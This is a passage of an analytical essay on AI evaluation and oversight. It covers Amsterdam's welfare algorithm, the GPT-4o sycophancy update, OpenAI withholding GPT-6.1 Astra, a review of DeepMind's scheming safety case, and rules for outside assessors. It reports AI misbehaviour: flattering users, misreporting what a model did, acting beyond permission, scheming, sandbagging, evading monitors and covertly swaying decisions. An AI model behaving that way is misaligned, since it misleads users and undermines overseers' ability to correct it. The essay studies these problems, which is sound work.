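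Both studies are therefore modest evidence that validation prevents recalls. They are even weaker evidence about how well validation predicts performance, because they record whether a manufacturer reported a validation study but not what it found. A device could have been 95% accurate in its trial and 80% accurate in hospitals, and the data would not show the drop if nobody recalled the device.

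### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check allows a closer comparison, because the city measured the same kind of error before and during use. The model flagged welfare applications that seemed to need investigation. It used 15 inputs, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, and the city chose a type of model specifically so that people could follow how it worked. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed it. The city could not legally share applicants' records, so the reporters sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports describes this process in *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

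Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and had staff check the flagged applications. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

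The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and doing the reverse among cases that had not. Most of the gap disappeared on the test data. But when the city used the new model on real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men.

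The alderman responsible stopped the project that November, and the city council later agreed. The city and the reporters disagree about how well the model worked. The city reported on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that warranted one.

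The pilot cannot settle this, because the model replaced the old process completely and nobody knows what staff would have done with the same applications. If the city had sent half of the applications to staff at random, it could have compared the two directly and learned more about the bias. The bias may have reversed because the correction went too far, because the applicants had changed since 2022, or because staff judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. It is easier to explain why the model flagged too many applications. More than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas staff had been flagging only about 7% of people on benefits.

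The case is good evidence that passing a fairness test does not guarantee fairness in use, even for a model that people can read, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. The small trial was still useful because the city found the problem before adopting the model permanently.

### Making a claim that can fail

Before the pilot, Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than a member of staff. The entry gave no rates for either claim and did not define what would count as more equal, so a reader would have struggled to tell afterwards whether the city had been right.

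OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was much less accurate but much easier to check. The researchers predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and fixed in advance the grader and the measurement period, 7 to 21 days after release. They then published the real rate, so anybody can see that the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. In a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers argue that all safety evaluations should be forecasts of this kind, with a scorecard after release.

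All three parts are necessary. Without a stated rate, almost any outcome can seem consistent with the claim. If the developer can change the grader after release, it can also change the result, perhaps without meaning to. And unless someone compares the forecast with the outcome, nobody learns whether it was accurate. OpenAI again published estimated rates of disallowed content in its safety report for GPT-5.5, but readers will be able to judge those estimates only if the real rates are published too. It would help if developers also gave a range, since a single number doesn't show how large an error counts as a failure.

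Publishing the registered forecasts also meant that Williams and colleagues could not quietly drop a comparison that turned out badly. While checking their analysis, they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change guess look worse. With the correct rate, the simulation did slightly worse on average than the no-change guess, instead of slightly better.

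Our lender could make a claim of the same kind about its neural network, such as that between 94% and 96% of the men it approves, and the same share of the women, will make every payment in their first year. It could promise to publish both figures 15 months after launch. If the figure for women turned out to be 88%, anyone could tell, without understanding the network, that the prediction had failed.

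## Case reports: release decisions, outside reviews and who may assess

A bad test result changes a release only if someone is willing to act on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model despite unease among its own testers, and in September 2026 it held one back because of its test results.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

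OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened. Before the launch, the company had several kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
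- Some of the staff who tested the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet led to a release test. The decision-makers therefore had to weigh a vague unease against favourable numbers. They relied on the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

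The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval will produce more of it, and a trial that measures approval will show this as an improvement. Similarly, the health model that ranked patients by cost looked fair as long as the auditor also used cost. OpenAI had also tested several of the changes separately. Each looked beneficial, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

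OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, and to let concerns about deception, reliability or personality block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. The new tests should help detect the next sycophantic model. The second promise matters more for problems that nobody has named yet, but it is harder to keep, because OpenAI will again have to weigh a tester's unease against good scores and a launch date.

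### GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

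The same test results might not have stopped a release in April 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress and they did not directly block a launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. By September it had also tightened its alignment thresholds and introduced an alignment evaluation that it says can block even internal use of models like GPT-6 Astra.

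This is good evidence that a test can stop a release at OpenAI, but weak evidence of how often that happens. If managers had overruled similar results for other models, the public might never have heard about it. The tests also may not have been the only reason for stopping this release. Several companies' models had broken into real systems during security tests over the summer, so releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have risked OpenAI's reputation. To judge how strict the standard was, an outsider would need the failure rates and a threshold that OpenAI had fixed in advance.

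Nobody will learn whether the decision was right, just as a lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. GPT-6.1 Astra might have behaved better in use than in tests, like the models Hsu and Arnesen studied. But the finding that it was worse than its predecessor depends less on how realistic the tests were.

### Nine tests of one ability

A strict threshold is of little use if the tests behind it measure the wrong thing. Outsiders can seldom check this, but Google DeepMind made it possible for Gemini 2.5 Pro by publishing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

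1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about itself and its surroundings to exploit them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities, judging by its results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months and worked mainly from published documents. They found that nine of the eleven awareness tests measured the same ability, noticing that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs, so there were in effect about three different tests.

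The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the tests are independent. Suppose that a model with situational awareness would still fail any one kind of test half the time. If eleven tests were independent, it would fail them all about once in 2,000 attempts. If nine of them always gave the same result, it would fail them all once in eight attempts.

A model might also fail the configuration tasks because it stops too early or uses the tools badly. Each test ran in a single session, so the results don't cover a model that learns about its situation gradually through stored memories.

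Barrett and colleagues thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim real support. In one, the model had to hide evidence of what it had done, and in the other it had to get past a monitor. They counted two others as weak evidence against the claim, including one in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being caught. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

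The reviewers also disputed the first step, which assumes that ordinary oversight stops anyone who is not exceptionally stealthy. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any stealth. Their other main example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes through a software error in 2012. This example is less convincing because the reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, which weakens an argument about scheming, although a saboteur could presumably get a damaging change approved in the same way.

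Some of the reviewers' criticism seems too demanding. They held the safety case to the standard of a release decision, though they acknowledged that DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They also faulted it for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, but Mahran's theorem suggests that no test of behaviour could prove this. It would be more reasonable to ask DeepMind to train the model on a correct example and see whether its score jumps, as the auditors did in the AI Security Institute's contest.

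DeepMind had already listed several of these weaknesses, including possible sandbagging and human comparison scores that came from very few people. It clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review contains no reply to the criticisms. The reviewers needed only a published description of each of the nine tests to reach their finding about them, not access to the model.

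### What benchmarks measure

Many published tests cover less than their names suggest. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, or whether each measures what it is named for. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained.

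| What the creators of the benchmark did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when benchmark creators defined what they were measuring, the definition was contested in 47.8% of cases. This was a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which often try to measure something like "harmlessness".

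The choice of questions can also distort a score. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, does not allow calculators, so its questions involve convenient numbers. A model that does well on them may still do poorly on the same problems with large numbers.

The lack of statistics matters most when scores are close. Two equally good models that each get around 80% on 500 questions would differ by at least three percentage points almost a quarter of the time, yet many readers who see scores of 82% and 79% will conclude that the first model is better.

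These figures depend on the experts' judgement. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies haven't published at a conference, so it can't establish how good the tests behind release decisions are. Those tests could be better than the published ones, since companies have more money and can use real traffic, or worse, since nobody outside has reviewed them.

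One remedy is to measure the same ability in several ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes the many benchmarks of mathematical reasoning and recommends the formal models that psychologists use to check whether a set of tests reflects the trait it is supposed to. This can work only if the tests are different enough, since scores on nine tasks about configuration files would probably agree whatever the tasks measured.

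### How oversight could get harder

Better tests would still depend on features of today's models that may not last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, drew on the literature and on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. One is already under way, as models get better at recognising tests. Others depend on design choices that developers have yet to make:

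- A model might reason in its internal activity instead of in text, leaving nothing for a monitor to read.
- It might store memories as lists of numbers, which people can't read either.
- Its weights might keep changing while it is in use, so that an auditor's findings would gradually go out of date.

In a summary of the study, Jordan Taylor (2026) says methods for looking inside models are a promising backstop but are not yet mature enough to make up for such losses. Some developers have begun using simple probes in products, but more advanced tools remain experimental. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many features that oversight depends on are not routinely tracked.

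The number of pathways does not measure the danger. If there were 20, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 88%. That chance would be lower if several followed from the same design choice, and any one of them might weaken only one kind of oversight. Taylor's informal view of the present situation is "Not great, not terrible". The study is a careful collection of expert judgement and does not measure how fast oversight is getting worse.

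The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how much developers can rely on testing before release:

- Will models that reason internally replace those that reason in text? If so, developers will lose one of their best sources of evidence.
- Is it enough to watch what a model does and block or undo suspicious actions? If it is, developers have less need to show in advance that the model is aligned.
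- Do *honeypots*, controlled scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence? Many alignment tests are of this kind.
- If developers train a model to be honest about its reasoning, will it also be honest in real use?

Existing experiments help most with the third question. They give reason to doubt a passing result when the model suspects it is being tested, but developers would be unwise to give up tests that can produce results like those for GPT-6.1 Astra.

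Watching a model's actions works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as deleting a log. It would work badly for a lender's language model that marked applicants down for their postcode, because each refusal would look ordinary.

### Rules for outside assessors

If outside reviewers can find problems like DeepMind's nine similar tests, it matters who gets to review a model and how long they have. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is short, but it could be enough for a review like the one by Barrett and colleagues, which took about four person-months, or three weeks' work for six people working full-time. However, that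 review included only one round of comments and no testing of the model.

The government did not at first publish the framework for these reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged the president to release it. The objection is serious because the public can't tell what a model has passed if only the government and the developers know the criteria.

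On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and the Axios report by Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of it as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation.

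In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord calls for outside assessors but does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that designed its safeguards, ask it to examine only those safeguards, and still meet the commitment. The objection is valid, even though Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements.

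Illinois has gone further than other states. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A legal duty doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but a yearly audit can't inform most release decisions. Williams and colleagues studied four OpenAI releases from a period of about eight months, so a company could release several models between audits. Yearly audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, for instance whether anyone overruled a blocking test. Their usefulness will also depend heavily on who decides what they cover. New York's hiring law, for example, left employers to judge whether it applied to them.

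### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation under which evaluators would work inside frontier companies, in addition to mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

There is a good case for placing evaluators inside companies. In the blind trials, access to training data and permission to train the model further helped auditors more than most other tools, and both are easier to arrange on a company's premises. Barrett and colleagues had to guess whether DeepMind's "internal deployment" meant one laboratory or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees. An evaluator on site could have asked. Evaluators inside a company could also examine models that staff use before any release. And in April 2025, an evaluator who talked to OpenAI's testers might have heard that GPT-4o felt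 wrong, even though the scores showed nothing unusual.

One objection is that such rules would serve the companies they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei runs one of the companies that could most easily afford to comply, and Desai warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller firms. These concerns are a reason to limit the requirement to the largest developers and to keep them from writing its details, but only a weak reason to leave those developers unexamined.

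Evaluators who work in a company's offices and depend on its staff for access may also lose their independence and become reluctant to delay its launches. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that managers may press internal auditors not to report bad findings before a scheduled release. It recommends a separate review board and a ban on retaliation. An on-site outside evaluator could face the same pressure, especially if the company can end the contract.

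Even an evaluator who resists this pressure may be unable to tell the public what they found. Companies have legitimate reasons to remove security details from a report, but a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a network diagram or a failed test. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers say the missing evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

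These objections affect how much the extra access is worth. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds 80% of serious faults but gets only half of those into the final report. The public then learns of 40%, the same as from an outside evaluator who finds 40% and publishes them all. The company might fix the faults left out of the report, which would be a benefit, but nobody outside the company could check.

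Embedded evaluators therefore seem worth having, provided the developer cannot dismiss them or edit their findings. A regulator could appoint them, pay them from a levy on the companies, and receive their full reports. The public version could mark and explain each deletion. Desai suggests that assessors disclose their business relationships before starting and state what they did not examine, which would take little effort. The regulator could also test candidates on a model with a planted fault and a sound one before letting them assess a real release.
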